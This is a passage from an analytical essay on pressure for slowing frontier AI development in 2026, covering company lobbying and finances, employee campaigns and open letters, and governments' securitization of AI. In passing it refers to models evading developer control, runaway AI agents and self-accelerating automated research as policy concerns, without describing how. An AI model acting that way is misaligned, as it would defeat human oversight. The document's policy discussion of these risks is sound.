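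Amodei's reasons for rejecting a pause concern both ability ("infeasible") and willingness ("undesirable"). A reliable agreement with China would remove his objection that China would continue, but not his objection that a pause would deprive people of medical treatments for no good reason. He does not oppose every sort of pause, however, since Anthropic called in June 2026 for a mechanism that would allow a globally coordinated one, as Axios reported.

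Lifland proposes the opposite order. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This disagreement depends largely on how long it takes to make very powerful AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown can't be enough. Amodei's proposals make more sense if most of the necessary safety progress could be made in a year or two.

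### Debts and shareholders

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing of 2 November. In the same filing, the company disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company is counting on very fast growth.

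These commitments limit Anthropic's ability to concede in a way that the payoff table leaves out. A long halt would hold back its growth while its bills kept coming due, even if every rival had halted too. In the decision rule, this is part of C, the cost of the concession itself. An agreement with rivals would remove L but not C, so a halt might also require suppliers and lenders to renegotiate.

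Shareholders appear to be less of an obstacle to short delays. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh a public purpose against profit. The Straits Times reported that the company's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, on the morning Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period. The week before, they had fallen below their initial price of $83. One morning's trading proves little, but investors did not obviously punish a six-week delay.

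The political scientist Dave Karpf draws a harsher conclusion from the company's finances. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), written before the share sale, he noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and had told investors of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but does not want Amodei to set the pace of development. Anthropic's success also gives it more slack than its rivals, so it is harder for Anthropic than for a struggling competitor to claim that it cannot make concessions.

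### Lobbying as a test of willingness

A law that binds every company means that none loses ground to rivals by slowing down alone. If rivals are all that keeps a company from slowing down, it should welcome a strict law, so a company that opposes one needs another explanation. A company's lobbying is therefore better evidence of its willingness to slow down than its speeches about the dangers of racing.

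Anthropic's early record on this test was fairly good. In June 2026, it asked Congress not to block state AI laws without passing a "rigorous" federal one, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*. But in October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices, and many AI safety advocates thought the bill was far too weak.

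Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or to independent evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026), the journalist Shakeel Hashim points out that the court would have to consider the harm a blocking order might do to the developer. One critic noted that the draft did not also tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model unblocked.

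The draft would also have overridden frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. But he found some improvements over the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill already before Congress, including better rules on company security.

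Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the damage threshold came from California law, that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model, and that some members of Congress would not support a bill that left state regulation untouched. He promised to revise the language on state laws, a promise also reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

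Amodei's second essay, six weeks later, was considerably stricter.

| Issue | Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking a model | The Commerce Department must win a court order | The government can block releases and internal training through a defined process |
| Outside evaluators | They certify themselves | Government agencies or organisations that they license test the models |
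| State laws | Federal law overrides state laws on frontier AI | States can go further in most areas |
| Waiting period | None; Cimino said some pacing ideas were too new to draft | 60 to 90 days at first |

Competition from rivals cannot explain the draft's weakness, because the draft would have applied to them too. Hashim attributes this weakness to Anthropic's business interests and its fear of an executive branch that had already targeted the company. That fear is a reason to want courts involved, but hardly a reason to let evaluators certify themselves. The essay suggests that Anthropic is willing to accept much more, although an essay commits a company to less than the text it gives legislators. The next draft will be better evidence of what Anthropic will accept, especially if it contains the waiting period.

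OpenAI's record shows a similar contrast. Altman has said that slowing down as models become more capable is in everyone's interest. But according to Axios' article on the labs' appeals, Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI may have objected to the details of those bills, but it could not have objected that an audit requirement would apply to it alone.

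### From disclosure to a halt

The table ranks demands roughly from the easiest for the company to concede to the hardest. The order is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could easily change places.

| Demand | Main cost to the company | Could one company grant it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish risk assessments and report serious incidents | Staff time and bad publicity | Yes |
| Admit embedded evaluators | Some secrecy | Yes; Anthropic has |
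| Move staff from capabilities to safety | Slower research | Yes, up to a point; Anthropic moved more than 100 |
| Hold back a model that fails safety tests | Weeks of sales | Yes, for weeks; OpenAI did |
| Wait 14 days before a new model helps to build the next | A short research delay with each model | Yes; Anthropic has promised to |
| Wait 60 to 90 days | Months of research | Perhaps, if it has a clear lead; otherwise it needs rivals or a law |
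| Stop training frontier models | The growth that pays for its commitments | Probably not for long; it would need rivals, governments and creditors |

Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, so a company with a lead of three or four months might stay ahead. The delay to the later milestone would be at least as long as that lead. A leading company could therefore try the longer wait with one or two models and stop if a rival came too close. Anthropic probably chose 14 days out of caution about its lead as well as strict necessity.

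Campaigners who want such a wait could ask each company to promise publicly that it will adopt one as soon as named rivals do. A company would lose almost nothing by promising until those rivals agreed, so it could not give L as its reason for refusing. Its lawyers might object that a public offer to rivals looks like an invitation to collude. The company could then ask the government to approve the offer first.

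## Employees as a channel for concessions inside AI companies

Competition between AI companies gives staff some power over executives, because researchers who are ignored may leave for a rival. It also limits what executives can offer them, because a company that slows down may lose customers.

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff showed how much power employees can have. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had guaranteed a job to anyone who left, and Fortune (2023) concluded that the threat of a brain drain ended the crisis. Altman returned within a week. But nobody has yet organised a comparable threat over safety. OpenAI's employees were defending their chief executive, and many also stood to profit from a planned share sale that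 his dismissal had put in doubt.

### Why executives listen to their researchers

Few people can do frontier research, so companies pay them highly. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers. An OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep such researchers.

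Employees also know things that outsiders have to guess. Campaigners could not tell whether Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay had changed its plans, but the people who schedule the training could. And an executive can treat a colleague's objection as technical advice, which is less embarrassing than giving in to a protester. This lowers R in the decision rule, the harm from being seen to yield.

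Staff can also call off most of the pressure they create. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects to lose 10 units from resignations if it refuses a demand, and that conceding would prevent 90% of that loss, or 9 units. The company might also lose 10 units from a street protest, but if the moderates outside can call off only 30% of it, a deal with them prevents a loss of only 3. A company that would lose 4 units by granting the demand would therefore concede to its staff but not to the moderates.

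### What limits their power

Staff who own shares lose money if slower development hurts the company, and those with unvested shares may lose them by leaving. The most valuable researchers are less constrained because they have negotiated favourable vesting schedules and may already be rich.

Resigning may also do little to slow AI. A researcher who moves from one frontier company to another slows the first and speeds up the second. One who quits the industry leaves the company with a staff that is less cautious on average. Resignations can still have an effect if others hear the reasons for them. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and publicly attacked its safety practices, and Curi reports that several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns.

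Mowshowitz expects AI employees to lose their leverage over time, as the invented example illustrates. If AI models could do half the work of the people who resigned, their departure would cost the company 5, and conceding would save only 4.5. If the models could do 60% of it, conceding would save 3.6, and the company would refuse. The few people who direct the models may become even more valuable for a while, but that would probably end if AI research became fully automated, so employees who want to slow that automation are also defending their own influence.

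### Four campaigns by employees

The campaigns below differ in what the staff wanted and in how long any gains lasted.

| Campaign | Demand | Numbers | Response | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, Google, 2018 | End a military contract and promise never to build warfare technology | More than 4,000 signatures, about a dozen resignations | Google let the contract expire and adopted a pledge on weapons | Google removed the pledge in February 2025 |
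| "Right to Warn," 2024 | Freedom to raise concerns about risk outside the company | 13 current and former staff | OpenAI defended its safety record | Limited legal protection in California |
| Joint letter on military AI, 2026 | Refuse uses that Anthropic had also refused | Hundreds at Google and OpenAI | OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon | Depends on the contract |
| Union drive, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Recognition, and a right to refuse projects | 1,000 to 1,200 eligible staff | Voluntary talks failed | Undecided |

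Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The employees who signed the letter against it made up about 5% of Google's workforce of roughly 85,000. They won largely because the contract brought in a tiny part of Google's revenue and the company lost little to rivals by giving it up, whereas it badly needed its AI specialists. Other contractors took over the work, so the protest affected which companies helped the Pentagon more than it affected the Pentagon's capabilities.

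The pledge was a larger concession, because it covered any technology whose main purpose was to injure people. It lasted less than seven years. When Google removed it, two senior executives described a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. The loss to rivals, L, had grown since 2018, and the employees had no contract or law they could use to enforce the pledge.

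Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024, employees held sit-ins at its offices over Project Nimbus, a cloud-computing contract with the Israeli government, and Google dismissed about 50 people. A month later, nearly 200 Google DeepMind staff signed a letter asking the company to end its military contracts. If radical colleagues make moderate ones easier to accept, the sit-ins should have improved the letter's chances, but Google kept the contracts. One failure does not rule out the effect, especially as meeting the demand would have cost Google much more than leaving Project Maven.

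In the joint letter of 2026, staff tried to deal directly with the competition between their companies. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and officials were negotiating with its competitors. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes the signatories' complaint that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in." The signatories hoped each company would hold out if it knew its rival's staff wanted to hold out too. But a company needs to know what its rival's executives will do, and the signatories could not promise that. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days, although it added wording against domestic surveillance after the deal drew criticism.

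### The union at Google DeepMind

A union could give staff a permanent organisation that can make and enforce agreements, which the signatories of a letter lack. On 12 November 2026, two British unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, which settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot at Google DeepMind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), about 1,000 staff would qualify. A union official said management had treated earlier talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise," while Google said it had acted in good faith throughout.

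*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) puts the number of staff at 1,200 and reports that many of the organisers joined because of the Israeli military's use of Google's technology. The organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, including work on automated killing and surveillance.

British law gives the staff only limited help. A new law gives unions access to workplaces, and Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*, reports that Google has let another union, Prospect, recruit on its premises. If the staff vote for recognition, Google will have to bargain with the unions, but by default only over pay, hours and holidays. Google would still have to consent to a right to refuse military projects, so the staff would need to use their bargaining power on those other subjects to get it.

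### Staff who want to warn the public

The signatories of "Right to Warn," published in June 2024, wanted companies to let employees talk to outsiders. They argued, in a passage quoted by The Hill, that without effective government oversight they were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements prevented them from speaking. They asked companies to do four things:

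- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks
- set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts
- support a culture of open criticism
- promise not to retaliate against staff who go public after other channels have failed

Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees (New York Post, 2024), and six withheld their names. They had good reason to be careful, because OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI ended this practice in May 2024, after journalists exposed it and shortly before the letter appeared, so the publicity probably achieved more than the signatures did.

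California has since turned part of the request into law. SB 53, its law on frontier AI, forbids companies to punish certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible manager. It also requires the largest developers to give employees a way to report anonymously within the company. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the most serious risks, and it does not cover reports to independent evaluators.

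That omission matters for three researchers OpenAI dismissed on 1 October 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) links the alleged violations to their work with an outside evaluation organisation. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that they had shared confidential material with an AI safety group. All three had recently posted publicly about AI safety.

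OpenAI said the three employees it dismissed had broken the "deep level of trust" it needs to keep its systems safe. A company has to protect some secrets, and a careless disclosure about a dangerous model could be dangerous. The public evidence does not show what the three disclosed or whether OpenAI would have treated less outspoken employees the same way. Their colleagues cannot easily tell either, and some will probably be more cautious about contacting evaluators. This weakens staff as a source of inside knowledge even if the dismissals were justified.

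### How OpenAI's staff influenced its politics

Employees have had a clearer success over OpenAI's political activity. The company's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs pro-AI candidates for Congress. A super PAC is a fund that can spend unlimited amounts on American elections. Leading the Future said the couple would give another $25 million in the first quarter of 2026.

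At a tense meeting in May 2026, staff pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to explain the company's links to the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June, OpenAI published a statement saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Lovely (2026) reports in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* that the company's chief strategy officer had given employees a preview. Ten days after the statement, Brockman told staff that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to donate more, in a message quoted by Stan (2026) in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*.

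OpenAI also dropped its support for an Illinois bill that would have protected AI companies from liability, and endorsed a much stricter one, SB 315. Seven employees went further and gave more than $215,000 to a rival super PAC that supports tighter safety rules, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's* that OpenAI workers' political giving matched that of Anthropic's side, not their own leaders'.

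The timing suggests that staff mattered, but there may have been other reasons. Brockman's second donation was already overdue before the May meeting. People close to the companies told Curi that executives had also adapted to a political backlash and closer scrutiny of safety incidents, and now prefer to shape regulation because they consider some of it inevitable. OpenAI says its policies follow from what it sees in its technology.

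These concessions also did little to set OpenAI back in the race, because a state law applies to its competitors too and a cancelled donation doesn't delay a model. They did little to weaken the opponents of regulation either, since Leading the Future had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer also reports that OpenAI's June statement left out Lehane's role in advising on the super PAC's creation.

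### "Pacing the Frontier"

The largest joint action by AI employees began on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Pacing the Frontier (2026) warns that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. Its signatories say that society may need the option to buy time, but they don't ask anyone to slow down now. Their only request is for the US government to back international work on the technical means and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI takes over its own development.

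The open letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes an early count that compared the signatures with the number of staff LinkedIn listed for each company.

| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures on the first evening | Staff on LinkedIn |
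|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

These shares are rough. Some of the 199 may work elsewhere in Google, which would make the figure for Google DeepMind too high. The signatories were unusually senior. They included Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic also officially endorsed the statement.

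People signed for different reasons. The Decoder reports that Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. It also reports that a Google employee thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

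### Soares and Mowshowitz on the wording

Nate Soares leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence. He was glad the statement existed but thought it was "softpedaling." The statement opens with the claim that a much better future is possible "but that outcome is not guaranteed," which he found a strange way to describe a serious risk of destroying civilisation. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

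Soares also objected to the phrase "emerging risks" because ordinary readers could take it to mean security breaches like the one at Hugging Face, while the signatories might privately mean human extinction. He doubted that security measures would help at all against machines that were rapidly improving themselves. He would have preferred to say that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control."

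Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's sentence was better but defended the organisers' wording, because the word "stop" would have lost them many signatures. He thought it was hard to say more without losing important names. The organisers asked only for preparation and chose "pace" over "pause," so people could sign even if they thought it was too early to slow down or disagreed about the danger. He considered the ambiguity deliberate and correct.

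Who is right depends on the statement's purpose. If officials mainly needed evidence that concern was widespread and respectable, more names were worth some vagueness. One of Mowshowitz's readers, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, commented that such signals give policymakers cover to act. If the aim was to explain the danger, Soares has the better case, because a legislator could read the whole text without learning that some signatories fear extinction.

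### Pressure on management or management's own position

Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios. Amodei signed it. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it, so it was not simply a company document, but it did not require OpenAI or Anthropic to give anything up. The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky replied, "It is their company. They could just stop." Another of Mowshowitz's readers said that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as in Altman's reinstatement, and that this one was aimed at government policy instead.

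Willison notes that after its endorsement, OpenAI signed another open letter, organised by Microsoft, in favour of AI models that anyone can download. A company can consistently support both positions, but the more capable such models become, the harder it will be to control the pace of frontier AI development.

For some signatories, however, the statement did involve dissent. In *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the launch list, 267 of the 1,134 signatures are anonymous. Employees who agreed with their boss would have had less reason to hide their names, though some may have feared future employers or the public. The list also includes 62 people from Meta. On the day they signed, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, attacked rival companies' talk of "doom" and said that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values."

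So the statement was mostly management's own position at Anthropic, a jointly drafted one at OpenAI, and a form of pressure at Meta. It may also have made it easier to press later demands on the companies. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that companies should start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. In a letter on 4 September, the lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to set up a joint pacing framework immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026). That month, Altman told staff that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and seek coordination with rivals. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* reports that this came after warnings from OpenAI scientists, among others. The breach itself could equally explain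 Altman's change of tone.

### Allies, partners or a separate source of pressure

Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founders are influential allies in their companies' leadership. The researchers who confronted Lehane were a separate source of pressure, because OpenAI feared losing their goodwill and perhaps their labour.

Staff are weaker as moderate partners. Executives can meet them without embarrassment, they matter to the company, and they can end the pressure they cause. But they depend on the company for their pay and often own its shares, so outsiders have little reason to trust them alone to confirm that it has kept a promise. Most also have no organisation that could negotiate for them. A recognised union at Google DeepMind could negotiate for staff there, and it would be harder to dismiss than three researchers.

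Employees who can pressure their company themselves may not need a radical flank. Google gave up Project Maven without facing a prominent group of outside radicals or making a formal agreement with anyone. This is evidence against the need for a moderate partner when the demand is simple and easy to meet.

There is little evidence that radicals outside the companies have strengthened the staff inside. Helen Gardener could point to the next suffrage demonstration when she asked Wilson for a meeting, but it is hard to find an AI researcher who used Stop AI's blockades or the 2025 hunger strikes in the same way. The rival super PAC that OpenAI staff funded credited pressure from inside and outside the company for Brockman's reversal, but it was not neutral, and the outside pressure came from journalists and politicians as well as protesters.

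The choice of "pace" over "pause" may be a sign that outside campaigners embarrassed some employees. PauseAI had made "pause" the name of its demand, and "pace" let people support preparations for a slowdown without appearing to join PauseAI. Moderates behave this way when they want to set themselves apart from radicals, although the signatories may simply have disagreed with PauseAI. Outside support did not protect the three dismissed researchers either. Campaigners condemned OpenAI in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), but only after the dismissals.

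## Governments that treat AI as a matter of national security

A company that cannot risk slowing down alone might be able to slow down if a law slowed its rivals too, and only governments can pass such a law. But governments increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security, and outsiders usually have less influence over security policy than over other policy.

Political scientists call this change in how a government handles an issue "securitization". In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde describe it as a process of persuasion. Someone with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares that a danger threatens the survival of something people value, such as the state. If an audience accepts the claim, leaders can take exceptional measures, such as keeping decisions secret, skipping normal procedures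 or limiting people's rights.

Buzan and colleagues use the term "securitizing move" for a declaration that the audience has not yet accepted. Their theory does not depend on whether the danger is real, since leaders can securitize an imaginary danger and neglect a real one. Buzan and colleagues generally regard securitization as a failure of ordinary politics, because it cuts short debate and bargaining.

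Later scholars, including Thierry Balzacq, complained that the theory is vague about who the audience is. In practice, the audience depends on the measure. A president who needs a new law has to convince Congress, but one who already has the legal power may only need to convince a few colleagues. Campaigners are unlikely to persuade an audience they cannot identify or meet.

Which danger leaders declare also matters. If they fear that China will build the most powerful AI first, the obvious response is to go faster, and a request for a slowdown sounds like a request to let China win. In the decision rule, this fear raises L, the loss to rivals. Fear that a model may help someone build a biological weapon or may escape its developer's control instead raises the harm from doing nothing, which makes testing and restricting models the obvious response. American policy in 2026 reflected both fears.

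### How security policy shuts campaigners out

Secrecy is the simplest barrier. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government access to advanced models for 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order also provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies.

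Officials finished the detailed framework for these reviews by 1 August and briefed leading AI companies on it three days later. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about this. They might have to decide whether to join a scheme without seeing its terms. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* had anticipated this problem.

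On 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) opens by praising the administration's work on AI, as Carrie Chapman Catt might have done. But the advocates had to ask to see the rules before they could ask for improvements. Secrecy also makes it harder for moderate groups to act as partners, because they cannot certify that a company has followed rules they are not allowed to read.

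Campaigners face a second barrier when security agencies take over the work. In May 2026, a Commerce Department centre was to lead the testing of models that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to share before release, according to giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The June order gave the main responsibility for secure deployment to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency, with Commerce in a consultative role. Campaigners can often comment on drafts published by Commerce's standards staff, but few have any contact with the National Security Agency.

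The choice of legal tool can have the same effect. When Congress rewrote the law on export controls in 2018, it exempted these controls from the usual duty to consult the public on new rules and from much court review. Officials can therefore restrict an AI model through export controls without giving campaigners a chance to comment, and campaigners can't easily challenge the decision in court.

Campaigners may also be accused of helping a rival state. Nolan describes a long-held belief that a pause in AI development would give China an advantage. Amodei, the industry's best-known advocate of slowing down, raises much the same objection to PauseAI as officials who want to speed up would.

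Finally, the authorities may treat the protesters as a threat. From 1983 to 1985, the FBI ran a terrorism investigation into the Committee in Solidarity with the People of El Salvador, an American group that opposed President Reagan's policy in Central America. The FBI brought no charges, and its director later disciplined six employees over the case. Such an investigation can damage a lawful group even if it finds nothing, because officials become reluctant to meet its members. PauseAI and Stop AI already faced questions after the attack on Sam Altman's home, and a government that saw AI companies as strategic assets would have more reason to question the two groups.

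### How a security argument can bind every company

Securitization can also help people who want limits, because a government that fears a technology can restrict every company at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company that adopts a safety measure alone would lose 3 from the measure itself, 1 from being seen to yield, 3 to American rivals and 1 to foreign ones. Adopting the measure would spare it 6 in disruption. Acting alone, the company would lose 8 to avoid losing 6, so it refuses.

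If a law covers all American companies, the company no longer loses 3 to American rivals. It also avoids most of the loss from being seen to yield, since obeying a law does not look like surrendering to protesters. The company now loses 4 to save 6, so it has no reason to fight the law. Nolan reports that, according to experts, staff at AI companies want the government to be involved because it could check that a slowdown was happening and hold every company to the same rules.

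The remaining loss, to foreign rivals, may be small for a company but large for a government that expects the leader in AI to dominate militarily. Officials who take control of AI because they fear a rival's lead may therefore decide not to slow it down for the same reason.

In the summer of 2026, the US government showed that it could hold back frontier models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers because officials decided its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. These interruptions to sales were larger than any that either company had accepted voluntarily by then.

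But the government did not restrict both companies at once. OpenAI could keep selling its models while Anthropic's were unavailable, which penalized the company that reached a dangerous capability first. A published threshold with a fixed waiting period would have treated the companies more equally. Nolan describes the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency, which also made it hard for outsiders to learn what would trigger the next restriction. The summer's events are good evidence that the American government can concede a slowdown, but poor evidence that it would agree to one campaigners asked for, because officials themselves chose which dangers to act on, which models to restrict and for how long.

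### From a new name in London to an accord in Washington

Britain took a milder step in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change made the institute a less promising partner for groups concerned with discrimination, but not necessarily for those worried about catastrophe.

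Neither effect of securitization was strong in this case. The institute stayed in the science department and kept publishing research, so it did not become closed to outsiders. Its new name gave it no power to compel companies. As Buzan and colleagues' distinction between a securitizing move and a completed securitization suggests, calling a subject "security" does not in itself bring exceptional measures.

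On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, several of them rivals, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (named as SpaceX in later statements). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it the same day. The Accord has four layers of controls, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). It set no dates for them, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) describes a meeting with officials on 3 December at which the companies agreed to some dates.

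| Layer | What the companies agreed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls on models | Announce a plan and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls on models | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team that checks the controls | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

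The dates are the same for all six signatories, so none falls behind the others by keeping them. In that respect the Accord is a joint concession, though a small one. The companies have to pay auditors and hold meetings, but they don't have to delay a model, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding" while telling the companies to police themselves. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

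The signatories' allies and critics have read the Accord very differently. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes Amodei telling reporters that it was only "a start." David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. Both readings are possible because the text mentions that laws or regulations may eventually follow. If the auditors' findings stay private and never delay a release, the Accord will have served mainly as a reason not to pass a law.

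The Accord's management also shows the move toward security officials, since the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, chairs the task force that oversees it. But the task force also has interests outside intelligence. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reported that it had commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, on biological and other dual-use risks, and on "model control and accountability." The last is close to the main concern of AI safety campaigners. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish in mid-February 2027.

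At the December meeting, officials and companies also discussed weaknesses that AI companies had recently found in cryptography. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes their assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat." Outsiders can't check this assessment because the details are secret, though there may be excellent reasons for the secrecy.

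### The channel between Washington and Beijing

A country that limits AI on its own still loses ground to foreign rivals, so the most ambitious proposals involve China. On 25 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents. China confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side. The two governments scheduled the next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that they had also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

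The AI communication channel between China and the US suits governments that see AI as a danger to security. It may prevent a runaway AI agent from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, and neither side has to give up any capability. But because neither gives up capability, the channel does not reduce what either would lose by slowing down alone. The two leaders also described the danger differently. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) notes that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi stressed that it must remain under human control.

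Channels like this can precede real limits. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their hotline in June 1963 and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. The hotline did not make the treaty possible, though, and they had already been discussing a test ban for years. Amodei applauds the new channel but wants the United States to pursue further coordination with China while keeping its export controls. China may not see coordination and export controls as compatible.

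### Who is open to whom in December 2026

The White House has the most power to act quickly but little interest in binding rules. In September, after several AI leaders had called for a slowdown, Sacks told the companies to slow down by themselves and stop asking for anything in return. He would rather let people sue over harmful products than require approval for models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He told CBS News that the fears were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

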